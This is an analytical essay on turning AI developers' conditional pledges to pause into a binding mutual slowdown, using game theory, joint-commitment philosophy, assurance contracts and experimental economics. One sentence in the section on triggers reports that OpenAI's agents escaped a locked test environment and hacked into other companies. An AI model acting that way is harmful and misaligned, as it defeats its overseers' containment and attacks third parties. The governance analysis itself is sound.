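# How conditional offers to pause AI development could become a binding mutual slowdown

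## Why willingness to pause does not by itself produce a pause

In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*, an essay about AI systems that might soon design their own successors. Claude was by then writing more than 80 percent of the code that the company added to its systems. At the end of the essay, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that they expected Anthropic would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier of AI capability verifiably did the same.

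A company or government that makes a statement like that is expressing conditional willingness, meaning it would slow down or pause if specified others did. The heads of several rival companies have since spoken in favour of going slower, but by the start of December 2026 they had not agreed on a joint slowdown. A slowdown can mean a pause, which stops specified development, or pacing, which only limits its speed. Some people who favour pacing reject pausing.

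### What each statement promised

Anthropic's statement in June that it "expects" to act was closer to a forecast than a promise, and it depended on two conditions. Developers needed systems to confirm that others around the world had stopped or slowed and that nobody was secretly using the pause to get ahead. The other frontier developers also had to slow down. Neither condition was met. Favaro and Clark thought a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. Someone would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates, and they left those questions open. They thought one lab could pause alone immediately, but that this would be much less useful because it "would change who the front-runner is" without starting any wider deliberation.

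In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) put the number at nearly 1,400 by mid-September. The signers' only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They made no promises, even conditional ones, about their own work or their employers'. They explained that they turned to government because every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, signed for a more modest reason, to help make the possible need for coordination common knowledge, so that each developer knows the others see it too. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told reporters that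 his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the July signers, went further on 12 September, proposing three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. This is the only unconditional step, and Anthropic committed to it immediately, whatever other companies did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This step depends on rivals, and also on governments, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones, as far as the difficulty of checking compliance allows.

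Amodei wrote that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Anthropic had promised outright to let inspectors in, but any shared limit on speed depended on others. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", even as it committed Anthropic to an experimental 14-day waiting period. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers that period "non-negligible". Amodei's rejection of a pause is in tension with the June essay, which said the world would be better off with the option of a temporary one.

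Amodei's rivals answered the September essay within hours. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" but made no promise and set no condition. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), and said that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI's later agreements with assessors do not meet that pledge. Two days later Altman added that OpenAI need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to begin. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reported that OpenAI was already writing safety cases, structured arguments that a piece of work is safe enough to go ahead, before any training run it expected to raise capability significantly. China's foreign ministry dismissed the American calls as fearmongering. Leicht and Singer suspect that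 Beijing's position could change once Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

On the evening of Amodei's essay, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He said that if they did not, people would know the proposal was a bid to capture the regulators. It is fair to ask why the American companies did not simply slow down if they meant what they proposed. The answer depends on what a developer stands to gain by racing while the others hold back.

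### The race as two different games

Suppose two developers each choose whether to pause or race, and neither can see the other's choice in time to react. The invented numbers below represent everything a developer cares about, including safety and profit. Only their order and rough size matter.

| What the developer and its rival do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 3 |
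| The developer races, the rival pauses | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| The developer pauses, the rival races | 0 | 0 |

The columns differ in a single entry. Let *p* be the developer's estimate of the chance that its rival pauses. In either game, pausing gives the developer 3 if the rival also pauses and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected payoff is 3*p*. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoff from racing is 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. This is always 1 more than the payoff from pausing, so the developer does better by racing even if it is certain that the rival will pause. Both developers therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused.

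In the assurance game, if a developer thinks its rival will pause with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 3*p* from pausing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Pausing is therefore better when *p* exceeds one half. A developer that is 60 percent confident in its rival will pause (1.8 against 1.6), and one that is 40 percent confident will race (1.2 against 1.4). Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, so whichever one everyone expects will happen.

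Axios called the AI race a classic prisoner's dilemma, and most writers on the subject use similar language. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Amanda Askell and colleagues, who described the race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem, in which all would gain from cooperating but each believes it is better off defecting. A developer that says "I would if they would", and means it, is describing a different situation, the assurance game, in which it prefers a joint pause, with a payoff of 3, to racing ahead of a rival that has stopped. The statement would be false for a developer in a prisoner's dilemma, because that developer would want to race as soon as its rival stopped.

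In Anthropic's June essay, Favaro and Clark expected their own company to join a verified pause, but they also called the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. Perhaps they think Anthropic would prefer to pause if others did, as in the assurance game, but fear that another developer would prefer to continue even then, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Felstead points out that each lab might believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going.

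Suspicion of this kind can keep two sincere developers racing. Suppose both have the payoffs of the assurance game, but each thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the other is really in a prisoner's dilemma and will race regardless. For *p* to exceed one half, each must then believe that a sincere rival would pause more than five times in six, even though that rival has the same doubts. Talk does little to remove these doubts, because an insincere developer has as much reason as a sincere one to say it is willing to pause. In either game, a developer that plans to race does better if its rival pauses (it gets 4 or 2, against 1 if the rival races).

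Each additional lab makes a pause harder to reach. Leaders of four labs spoke up on 12 September, so each lab had three rivals within the group. If one lab that keeps racing is enough to spoil the pause, and each rival decides independently, then each rival must be at least about 79 percent likely to pause for there to be a better than even chance that all three do. With Meta and one Chinese developer added, the figure rises to about 87 percent. The assumption that a single holdout spoils everything is harsh, but Leicht and Singer come close to it when they warn that the defection of one major developer would leave "almost as much risk".

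The developers' past conduct does not settle which game they are in. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on existential risk, called on all labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. Felstead argues that no lab could be confident that the others would pause, which fits both games equally well. Amodei argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, so there was little to do with the extra time. On his account, a joint pause was not yet worth the 3 it has in the table.

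The remedies for the two games differ, though. In the assurance game, confidence that rivals will pause is enough, whether it comes from good information about what they are doing or from pledges that take effect together. In a prisoner's dilemma, the agreement must also change the payoffs. Suppose a developer that races while its rival pauses can expect to lose an amount *f* in penalties, so that racing alone is now worth 4 − *f*. Once *f* exceeds 1, pausing is better than racing when the rival pauses, and at *f* = 2 the payoffs are exactly those of the assurance game in the table. Because *f* is an expected loss, the penalty itself must exceed 4 to deter cheating if inspectors catch only one cheat in four. A law that punishes racing whatever the rival does is stronger, since any expected loss above 1 then makes pausing the better choice at every value of *p*.

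Amodei compares the evaluators in his plan to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators are effective only because they are backed by serious government penalties. Leicht and Singer also want government to codify whatever the industry agrees to, so that nobody can defect.

Asking for less may also reduce the temptation to defect. Amodei contends that an international speed limit on self-improving AI, slowing it from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", would give up relatively little strategic advantage and could greatly improve safety, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported. If he is right, pacing could be an assurance game even where a full pause is a prisoner's dilemma. But he expects international agreement on such a limit to be difficult, and harder to reach than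 agreement on a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses or on shared testing before release.

### Who else joins and what danger appears

A commitment to slow down can depend on what other parties do or on what the technology does, and public statements often leave it unclear which. The participation condition specifies who else must join before the commitment binds. The trigger is the event or measurement, such as a test result or an amount of compute (the calculation used to train or run models), that activates an agreed duty to slow down or stop.

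Anthropic's June statement makes a pause conditional on others taking part but names no trigger for one. In November, Amodei named a trigger, writing that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that AI can be built safely, and he did not make this depend on anyone else. This loosely resembles an if-then commitment, which is a promise to stop or add safeguards if a model shows a named capability, whatever rivals do. However, outsiders can check a test result far more easily than a company's beliefs. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios reported that Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, which it did without requiring any rival to join first.

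Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme that uses both, which Felstead summarises. Developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a test, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause development of similar models. The developers investigate and mitigate the danger, and resume work once they meet defined safety thresholds. The failed test is the trigger. In the versions that rest on a formal agreement, the other developers' duty to stop meets the participation condition.

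The payoffs show why a mutual slowdown usually needs the two together. Suppose that in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a test reveals a danger that will lower each developer's payoff by 2 if anybody races, even if that developer has paused. A joint pause still yields 3, but racing alone drops from 4 to 2, mutual racing from 1 to −1, and pausing alone from 0 to −2. A joint pause is now better than racing ahead of a paused rival, so the shared danger has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game without any penalty. However, the danger gives no developer a reason to pause alone, because racing against a rival that races still yields −1 and pausing yields −2. *p* must therefore again exceed one half before pausing makes sense.

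There are two exceptions. An if-then commitment is enough when the danger falls only on the developer that runs the model, because a loss of 2 then makes pausing better whatever the rival does. Parties who want to stop immediately can set a date instead of a danger trigger. Otherwise, parties with a participation condition but no trigger could join in good faith and then disagree for months about whether it is time to pause. They may also disagree about what to slow. Leicht and Singer note that the industry has not settled whether "paced" development refers to model capabilities, compute allocation, or how a company divides its resources between deploying current systems and building new ones.

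### Competitive pressure as an excuse

Many of the people building frontier AI say publicly that it may be catastrophically dangerous, and they explain their carrying on by the pressure of competition. Pressure and necessity sometimes excuse conduct that would otherwise be wrong, but not if the person had a reasonable way out. This limit is called the escape condition. A driver who speeds because an armed passenger demands it has an excuse, but loses it by continuing to speed after the passenger gets out. If Favaro and Clark are right that pausing alone mostly changes who is in front, it may not be a reasonable way out for a developer. A binding offer that takes effect only when rivals accept the same terms is more plausibly one, because the developer making it never ends up with the payoff of 0 if the terms hold. If developers could make such an offer without giving up too much and have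 not done so, the race explains their conduct but does not excuse it. Their excuse is much stronger if the law forbids the offer, or if nobody could tell whether a rival was honouring it.

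## Wording conditional promises so that they take effect together

Suppose two labs each publish the sentence "We will stop training larger models once the other lab has stopped." Each has promised to stop second, so neither ever has to stop, and both can keep racing forever without breaking their word. This can happen even if both are sincere and each would most prefer a mutual pause, as in the assurance game.

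Black (2007) points out in *Two Theories of Agreement* that if two parties make promises that are each conditional on the other, neither breaks its promise if both do nothing. One party could break the deadlock by committing unconditionally, but then the two commitments would no longer depend on each other, which Black also considers a defect.

Anthropic's statement of June 2026 comes close to the faulty form. Read literally, its condition is met only if the other frontier developers slow down, not if they promise to. If OpenAI and Google had published the same sentence on the same day, all three companies could have kept training without contradicting it. Favaro and Clark probably meant a simultaneous stop, since they also wrote of labs "agreeing to stop under the same conditions", but that has to be written into the promise.

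### Velleman and Gilbert on "I will if you will"

Philosophers who study joint action found the same deadlock in much smaller examples. In Velleman (1997), *How To Share An Intention*, one person says "I'll go for a walk if you will" and the other answers "Then I will." If each were waiting for the other to start walking, both would stay at home. Velleman solves this by making each person's action conditional on the other's commitment, an idea he takes from earlier work by Margaret Gilbert. "I will if you will" then means roughly "I'm willing if you're willing."

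This works because each speaker makes a commitment by saying the sentence. The first commits to walking on the condition that the second commits likewise. The second speaker's "then" acknowledges the first's commitment, and the reply supplies the commitment the first required. Both conditions are now met, though neither speaker has started walking, and the two remarks together amount to "we will". On Velleman's account, the speakers go for the walk because staying in would now make their own words false.

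Velleman also distinguishes an intention from a prediction. Someone who predicts a walk describes it as something that would happen whether or not anyone announced it, while someone who declares an intention to walk means the declaration to help bring it about. A rival willing to pause if Anthropic committed itself could not safely treat the June forecast as that commitment.

Gilbert (1993), in *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, rejects the standard view that an agreement is an exchange of promises. She thinks that in a real agreement the parties' obligations begin together, and that neither obligation survives if one party breaks the agreement. In her example, Mike and Jane agree that he will walk the dog at three and she will feed it at five. If they had merely exchanged promises, Mike would have been bound as soon as he spoke, before Jane had promised anything, and Jane would still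 owe him the feeding even if he failed to turn up at three.

She considers two kinds of conditional promise and thinks neither rescues the standard view. In the first, Mike says that if Jane promises to feed the dog, he promises to walk it. Both may become bound at the moment Jane promises, but each stays bound even if the other defaults. In the second, as in the labs' deadlock, each promises to act if the other acts. Neither then has any reason to act until there is some reason to believe the other will, and the promises don't provide one.

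Gilbert's alternative is a joint commitment. Each party openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the others. Nobody is committed until everybody has done this, and after that no party can cancel the commitment alone. She compares it to a lock that needs at least two keys, where each party holds only one.

Velleman and Gilbert agree about how a shared commitment starts but disagree about what the parties have then created. Velleman thinks their interlocking intentions are already a shared intention and need no further commitment. By 1993, Gilbert was calling "conditional commitment" a relatively crude description of what each party expresses, because each is ready for a single commitment that belongs to all of them. The difference matters when a party wants to leave. In Velleman's account, the parties are held by their own psychology, for instance by a wish not to have spoken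 falsely, whereas in Gilbert's they owe each other performance. That wish might be enough to make a person act, but it is a weak restraint on a company that could take the lead by cheating. Velleman's account is therefore more useful for wording the promises that start a pause, and Gilbert's for defining the obligations that should follow.

### Working out who is bound

Velleman's speakers can easily commit "likewise" because there are only two of them and they say nearly the same thing. Developers will want different conditions. One might pause with a single rival, while another insists on three. Counting signatures is then not enough, because a developer can sign and still not be bound. Suppose C will pause only if three others do, and three others sign. If one of those three is waiting for a company that never signs, a rule that counts signatures would make C pause with only two others.

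The repair is for each developer to state its condition in a common form: "We will stop from this date if at least *k* other developers, or the developers named here, are bound to stop too." Someone then works out who is bound:

1. Count every developer that has signed as in.
2. Check each developer's condition against the list of those still in.
3. Remove every developer whose condition fails.
4. Repeat the check on the shorter list until it removes nobody.

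Whoever remains is bound, and all of them become bound at the same moment. The others owe nothing.

Suppose four labs have signed conditional promises to pause. A will pause if one other lab does, B and C will each pause if two others do, and D will pause only if a fifth lab, E, which has not signed, does. The table shows the result under these conditions, then the result if C requires three other labs instead of two.

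| Check | C needs two others | C needs three others |
|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C and D are in; D drops out because E is missing | A, B, C and D are in; D drops out because E is missing |
| Second | A, B and C are in; every condition holds | A, B and C are in; C has only two others and drops out |
| Third | | A and B are in; B has only one other and drops out |
| Fourth | | A is alone and drops out |
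| Result | A, B and C are bound | Nobody is bound |

C's extra demand prevents the entire pause. In the second case, though, E could bind all five to pause by signing with a condition that the other four satisfy.

It matters that the procedure starts with every lab included. If it started with none and added each lab once its condition was met, none of the four would ever join, because each needs another to join first. That would recreate the original deadlock. The same set of promises can be consistent with both "everybody is bound" and "nobody is bound", so the text has to specify which outcome counts.

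Starting from the full list produces the largest group whose members satisfy one another's conditions, provided that no condition becomes harder to meet as more developers join. Take any group whose members satisfy one another's conditions. All of them are on the list at the start, so each has at least the participants it requires, and neither the first check nor any later one removes them. A lab that would pause only if a particular rival stayed out could change this result, so the common form should not allow such a condition.

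The procedure also changes a developer's decision about whether to sign. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a developer gets 4 by racing while its rival pauses. But if the rival's promise lapses unless both sign, refusing to sign leads to a race, in which each developer gets 1. If both sign and comply, each gets 3. Even a developer that would prefer to race while its rival pauses should therefore sign. Once the rival has paused, however, the developer can again get 4 by cheating, so its signature is poor evidence that it will comply.

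When more than two labs are involved, one can gain by staying out. In the first example, D keeps racing while A, B and C pause. If D alone could spoil the pause, the other three asked for too little and should have named D in their conditions. A lab can also ask for more than it needs. If C would have been content with two partners, it gained nothing by requiring three, because with the other promises fixed, a stricter condition can shrink the final group but never enlarge it. C might hope that its demand will persuade D to sign without E, but it is risking the whole pause on that.

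The same check can deal with Gilbert's worry about obligations that outlive the agreement. If C is caught cheating in the first example, the judge removes C and runs the check again. B needs two partners and now has only one, so it is released, and then A is released too. If B had needed only one partner, A and B would have stayed bound to each other. Gilbert's rule for everyday agreements would free them both even then, because under it a breach ends the agreement for everyone. That rule seems too blunt for a pause among several labs, since one small developer could end the pause for all the others by cheating. The drafters have to choose between the two rules in advance.

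### What the promise must specify

The procedure can work only on promises complete enough to check. A promise needs five items, and Anthropic's June statement, the most explicit of the conditional offers, includes only part of one.

| Item | What a usable promise specifies | Anthropic's statement, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | A list of developers, and a rule for adding new ones | Partly filled: developers "at or near the frontier", in several countries, with none named |
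| Act | Which work stops or slows, and by how much | Blank: "slow down or temporarily pause" |
| Evidence | What proves that a party has signed, and what proves that it has stopped | Blank: "in a verifiable manner", using systems still to be built |
| Date | When signing closes, when the duty begins and when it ends | Blank |
| Judge | Who decides whether a condition is met or a party has cheated | Blank |

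The employees' July letter contains no promise, so it specifies none of the five items. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed the letter. Endorsing it commits neither company to stop anything. Amodei's September proposal went a little further on the parties (companies in democratic countries first) and the evidence (outside evaluators), but it did not specify the act.

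Naming the promised act is difficult. Velleman notes that "likewise" creates a puzzle, because what I intend depends on what would count as the same intention in you, which in turn depends on what I intend. Some philosophers have proposed that two intentions match if they use the same words. Velleman objects that this would commit him to act with somebody who says "will" and means "won't". Two labs that both promise to "pause" could easily have a similar problem if one means that it will halt training and the other that it will delay a release. Identical wording is useful only if the definitions are also identical and one judge interprets them for everybody.

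A lab's promise to pause should take effect once the lab knows its rivals are willing to pause too, and proof that they have actually stopped should be a condition for continuing. Velleman points out that "I will if you will" carries an unstated condition, that I recognise you as willing. Two people in conversation can take that for granted, and a public register of signed promises could show labs that their rivals are willing. A lab that insists on proof that its rivals have stopped before it stops itself recreates the deadlock in which each waits for the other, however good the inspectors are. The promise must also set the standard of proof, since Favaro and Clark treat the ability to detect violations as a lower standard than the ability to verify compliance.

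A gap between signing and stopping gives the judge time to run the check. *Boomerang*, a protocol meant to defuse some races to commit first, also uses a compulsory delay, and commitments don't bind until it ends. Each participant then confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make that choice depend on what others have already decided. This lets developers reconsider, but it also lets a developer sign, wait to see who else has signed, and then withdraw. The removal procedure is stricter, because only a failed condition can release a developer after signing closes.

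The judge could be an auditor that all the labs share. Felstead describes a version of Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme in which each lab contracts separately with one auditor, who runs the capability tests and triggers the pauses. The same auditor could keep the register and work out which labs are bound.

With all five items filled in, a promise might read: "From 1 June until 30 November we will start no training run larger than the largest we have completed, if at least two other developers on the attached list are bound by this text when signing closes on 1 May. The auditor named below will use the removal procedure to decide who is bound, and will inspect our computing records each month to decide whether we have complied." If three listed developers sign that text, all three are bound on 1 May, and none has to stop before the others.

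## Assurance contracts for developers and their staff

When every lab attaches the same condition to its promise, the result is an assurance contract, a pledge that binds only if enough others make it by a deadline. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks what labs have promised, recommends something similar for steps that would hurt a lab and be ineffective if it acted alone. It recommends that labs commit to such steps on condition of assurance that all the other frontier labs will take them too, and that they explain how they could get that assurance.

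The organiser of an assurance contract publishes the text of the pledge, a threshold and a closing date. Labs sign publicly or stay out. On the closing date the organiser counts the signatures. If there are enough to meet the threshold, every signatory must pause from the agreed date; otherwise none of them is bound. Without a closing date, signatories could wait for years, not knowing whether one late signature would oblige them to pause. In a variant that the economists Andreas Reischmann and Jörg Oechssler call the binary conditional contribution mechanism, each participant names its own threshold, much as the labs do in the removal procedure.

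The economist Alex Tabarrok (1998) explains assurance contracts in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* with the example of a town that needs a dike. A resident who helps when too few others do wastes effort worth 100. If everyone helps, each gains 900, but a resident who stays at home while the others build gains 950. Residents might therefore stay at home because they fear wasting their effort or because they hope to get the dike without working. If the mayor promises that work will start only when enough people have turned up, residents no longer risk wasting their effort. If work will start only when everybody has turned up, they also can't get the dike by staying at home, because it won't be built without them.

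The town may still flood, because the residents are now in an assurance game, in which each gains by agreeing only if enough others agree too. Even a small inconvenience, such as the walk to the town hall, is enough to keep a resident at home if they expect their neighbours not to agree, and if enough residents stay home, the agreement fails. A lab that signs a pause pledge also faces some inconvenience, perhaps nervous investors or questions from antitrust lawyers.

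### A bonus if the pause fails

Tabarrok's remedy is to pay people who pledged if the effort fails. In a dominant assurance contract, a sponsor sets a threshold of *K* acceptances. If fewer than *K* people accept, the sponsor pays each person who accepted a bonus *F*. If *K* or more accept, each of them pays *S* and everybody, including those who refused, gets something worth *V*. The contract is "dominant" when accepting is the best choice whatever the others do.

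Suppose five labs are considering a joint pause that would cost each lab $2 billion and bring it $5 billion in benefits. A foundation promises that if the pause doesn't go ahead, it will pay $50 million to every lab that pledged to join. The table gives one lab's gain in millions of dollars, assuming for now that a pause by four labs is worth as much as a pause by five.

| Other labs that pledge | Five must sign: pledge | Five must sign: refuse | Four must sign: pledge | Four must sign: refuse |
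|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Three | 50 | 0 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Two or fewer | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

When all five labs must sign, pledging is better in every row. Even a lab that expects a rival to refuse now has a reason to sign, so pessimism is no longer self-fulfilling. All five sign, the pause goes ahead and the foundation pays nothing. In theory, a bonus of one dollar would have the same effect, provided that signing is free.

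The unanimity rule also gives each lab a veto. Suppose one lab values the pause at $1 billion. If it expects the others to sign, it will refuse, because it would lose $1 billion by signing. The other four then miss a gain of $3 billion each, and the foundation owes them $200 million. Even a lab that wants the pause could demand payment for its signature, because its rivals gain their $12 billion only if it signs. Tabarrok's model leaves out this bargaining, because each participant can only accept or reject a single offer.

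Lowering the threshold to four removes each lab's veto but lets one lab benefit without signing. If the other four sign, the fifth gets $5 billion by staying out and only $3 billion by joining. In Tabarrok's solution exactly four labs sign, but the contract doesn't determine which four, and each lab would rather be the fifth. If they can't agree and each decides at random, signing and staying out have the same expected payoff when each lab signs with a probability of about 86 percent. There is then a 15 percent chance that fewer than four sign and the pause fails.

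The lower threshold looks even worse if the fifth lab's racing makes the pause less valuable to the other four. If it cut the value to $1 billion for each of them, each would lose a net $1 billion by taking part. A threshold of four is safe only if a pause by any four labs would benefit each of them.

Labs will also know their own valuations better than anyone else's. Tabarrok considers a case where each participant's valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range and the sponsor wants to maximise profit. With five participants, his formula gives a threshold of three and only an even chance of success. The chance of success improves when valuations are more alike. A foundation that wanted a pause more than a profit could offer a larger bonus to persuade labs with lower valuations to sign. However, a larger bonus would also attract labs that don't want a pause and are betting that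 somebody else will refuse, which would make signatures weaker evidence of who is willing to stop.

### Tests with students and donors

Economists have tested these ideas with threshold public-good games, in which players decide how much money to give to a common fund and everyone receives a reward if the fund reaches a set level. Adding a money-back guarantee makes the game a plain assurance contract.

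An early study, *Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (Dawes, Orbell and colleagues, 1986), found in three replications that the guarantee did no better than the standard game. Contributions rose significantly when the experimenters instead forced everyone to pay a fair share once the effort had succeeded. The researchers had expected this, because a guarantee that seems likely to work gives people a reason to let others pay. Data on players' expectations gave this explanation some support, but not enough to account for the whole result.

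Later experiments found more benefit from the guarantee. *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions* (Cadsby and Maynes, 1999) reports on 45 sessions of ten students, most lasting 25 rounds. Every student received 10 tokens a round, and the group needed 25, 50 or 75 tokens in total. The guarantee made no significant difference at the lowest threshold. At 50 tokens it raised the group's contributions in the last five rounds by about 24 tokens, and at 75 by about 60. A pause that fails without nearly all the leading labs has a high threshold, so the guarantee should help most with that kind of pause.

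Labs deciding whether to pause are most like the students who had to give all their tokens or none. In those sessions, a group reached the threshold if five of its ten students gave everything. With a guarantee, three groups playing for rewards of 11, 20 and 30 tokens per student reached it in 4, 8 and 10 of their 25 rounds, respectively. None of the six groups that played for the same rewards without a guarantee reached it more than three times. The guarantee clearly helped, but even the best group failed in most rounds.

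The size of the reward mattered too. *Step Returns in Threshold Public Goods* (Croson and Marks, 2000) combined a meta-analysis of earlier experiments with a new one, and found that people give more when the step return is higher. The step return is the value of the good to the whole group divided by what the group must give up to get it. The five-lab pause has a step return of 2.5, from $25 billion of benefits and $10 billion of costs. Of Cadsby and Maynes's three guaranteed all-or-nothing groups, the one with the closest return, 2.2, succeeded only four times in 25. Executives with a team of analysts may do better than students, but the pause could still fail even though each lab would gain $3 billion from it.

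Guarantees have had smaller effects on real donors. List and Lucking-Reiley tested refunds in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (2002), using a university appeal to 3,000 Florida households, divided into six groups that each had to fund a computer. Promising refunds raised total giving by about 20 percent, but through larger gifts and without any significant change in the number of donors. For a pause, the number of participants is what matters, because a lab cannot make up for an absent rival by making a larger commitment of its own. Seed money had a much larger effect than refunds. When the university had already secured 67 percent of the cost rather than 10 percent, participation more than doubled, from 3.7 to 8.2 percent, and donations rose nearly sixfold. An Australian charity trial, *Impact of Rebates and Refunds on Contributions to Threshold Public Goods*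 (2016), found higher participation when the charity offered refunds and rebates together, but only where it had no seed money.

The evidence for Tabarrok's bonus comes mainly from the laboratory. In *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, Cason and Zubrickas (2017) tested a version in which contributors to a failed campaign got their money back plus a bonus proportional to what they had offered. In theory, every campaign succeeds as long as the bonuses do not total more than the net value of the good. The five-lab example easily meets this condition, with at most $250 million in bonuses against a net value of $15 billion. Players in the experiment mostly responded to the bonuses as predicted, though they departed from the theory in systematic ways. Tabarrok has since run experiments with Cason and Zubrickas, and in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus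 Explainer* (2026) he declares that refund bonuses "work". He invented them, so he is not a neutral judge, but in these later experiments they could raise the rate of successful campaigns by half or more. Bonuses for early contributors alone did as well as bonuses for everybody and cost less.

### From small stakes to a few large firms

An organiser applying these results to a pause would have some advantages. Five labs can all talk to each other, unlike Cadsby and Maynes's students, and it is feasible to require all of them to sign. A foundation could also afford the bonus. But refunds work so well in experiments partly because contributors get back everything they put in, and a lab can't get back the time it spends paused. The guarantee therefore protects a lab only until the pause begins. If the pause collapses in its third month because one lab has cheated, the others have lost three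 months of work.

Labs also have a stronger incentive to stay out than the students in the experiments did. A student who gives nothing keeps 10 tokens without reducing the other students' rewards. A lab that keeps training while its rivals pause can take their customers and perhaps their lead, so its gain from refusing may far exceed the $5 billion in the table. Tabarrok also assumes that somebody can enforce the contract. Collecting a payment is much simpler than making a company stay paused for six months, and the $50 million bonus doesn't deter a lab from cheating once the pause has started. The fair-share result of Dawes and colleagues is therefore the most useful one for a pause, though it requires an authority that can compel every lab to take part.

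None of these players was in a race, but *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models one. Two developers compete to finish a series of steps and win a large prize. At each step, a developer can take safety precautions, which cost money and limit its speed to 1, or skip them and move faster, at 1.5 in the main examples. A developer that skips them risks a disaster in which it loses all its gains. When that risk is between about 33 and 78 percent, both developers would be better off if both took precautions, but each tends to skip them. Below that range, the model treats speed as better for everyone, and above it, developers choose safety without prompting.

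Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers that tended to copy whichever strategies earned the most. Two developers could agree to take precautions before they raced. If one then cheated, the other could slow it down by giving up some of its own speed. A developer that never agreed faced no punishment. When the risk was in the lower part of the dangerous range, the winning strategy was to offer a commitment, keep it with anyone who made the same one, race against anyone who refused, and punish cheats. Punishing every careless developer, whether or not it had promised anything, could also lead developers to take precautions, but it held them back even when the risk was low enough for speed to be worthwhile.

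The result depends on effective punishment. In the favourable case, the punisher lost 0.3 in speed to reduce the cheat's speed by 1, to a third of its former pace. When punishers lost as much speed as they took away, some cheats survived. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing instead of the developers. However, no lab can currently cut a rival's speed by two-thirds.

The model also has only two players, which removes the hardest part of the five-lab problem. A developer that refuses to commit cannot free-ride, because the other races against it. With five labs, four cannot pause with each other and still race against the fifth. Han and colleagues expect larger races to give the same broad results, but they left commitments among more than two players to future work. In their model, a disaster also takes gains only from the developer that took the risk, whereas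 many people who want a pause fear an accident that would harm everybody.

### A conditional walkout by researchers

Employees might sign an assurance contract even if their companies will not. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 proposal, suggested a pledge for individual employees. If at least *N* employees at each of the frontier labs signed, all the signers would stop work on advancing AI capabilities for at least *K* months. They could take holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or turn up and work only on safety. The idea came partly from biologists who agreed to stop work on mirror life, organisms made from mirror-image versions of natural molecules.

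The first stage would be a survey to find out whether lab employees would sign any version of the pledge and, if not, why. If enough were interested, a secure website would collect pledges under real names and check where each signer worked. The names would stay secret unless the threshold was met. Until then, the site would show only a running count for each lab, with the labs' names hidden. The seven labs on the provisional list were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

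The author argues that the count would be valuable even if nobody walked out, because a promise to make a personal sacrifice is stronger evidence of concern than another open letter. A failed pledge might also be useful, since governments would have less reason to let the industry regulate itself if researchers proved unwilling to act.

The pledge is incomplete as an assurance contract. It leaves *N* and *K* blank, which is reasonable before a survey, but it also has no closing date. Signers could leave a lab, have children or change their minds while the count slowly rose, and the author accepts that people should be able to withdraw if their circumstances change. Without a date after which nobody can withdraw, nervous signers could drop out just as the count approached the threshold. Requiring *N* people at every lab also recreates the veto. In the proposal's illustration, three labs have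 27, 98 and 125 signers. If *N* were 50, the first lab would block the other two, however many more of their employees signed.

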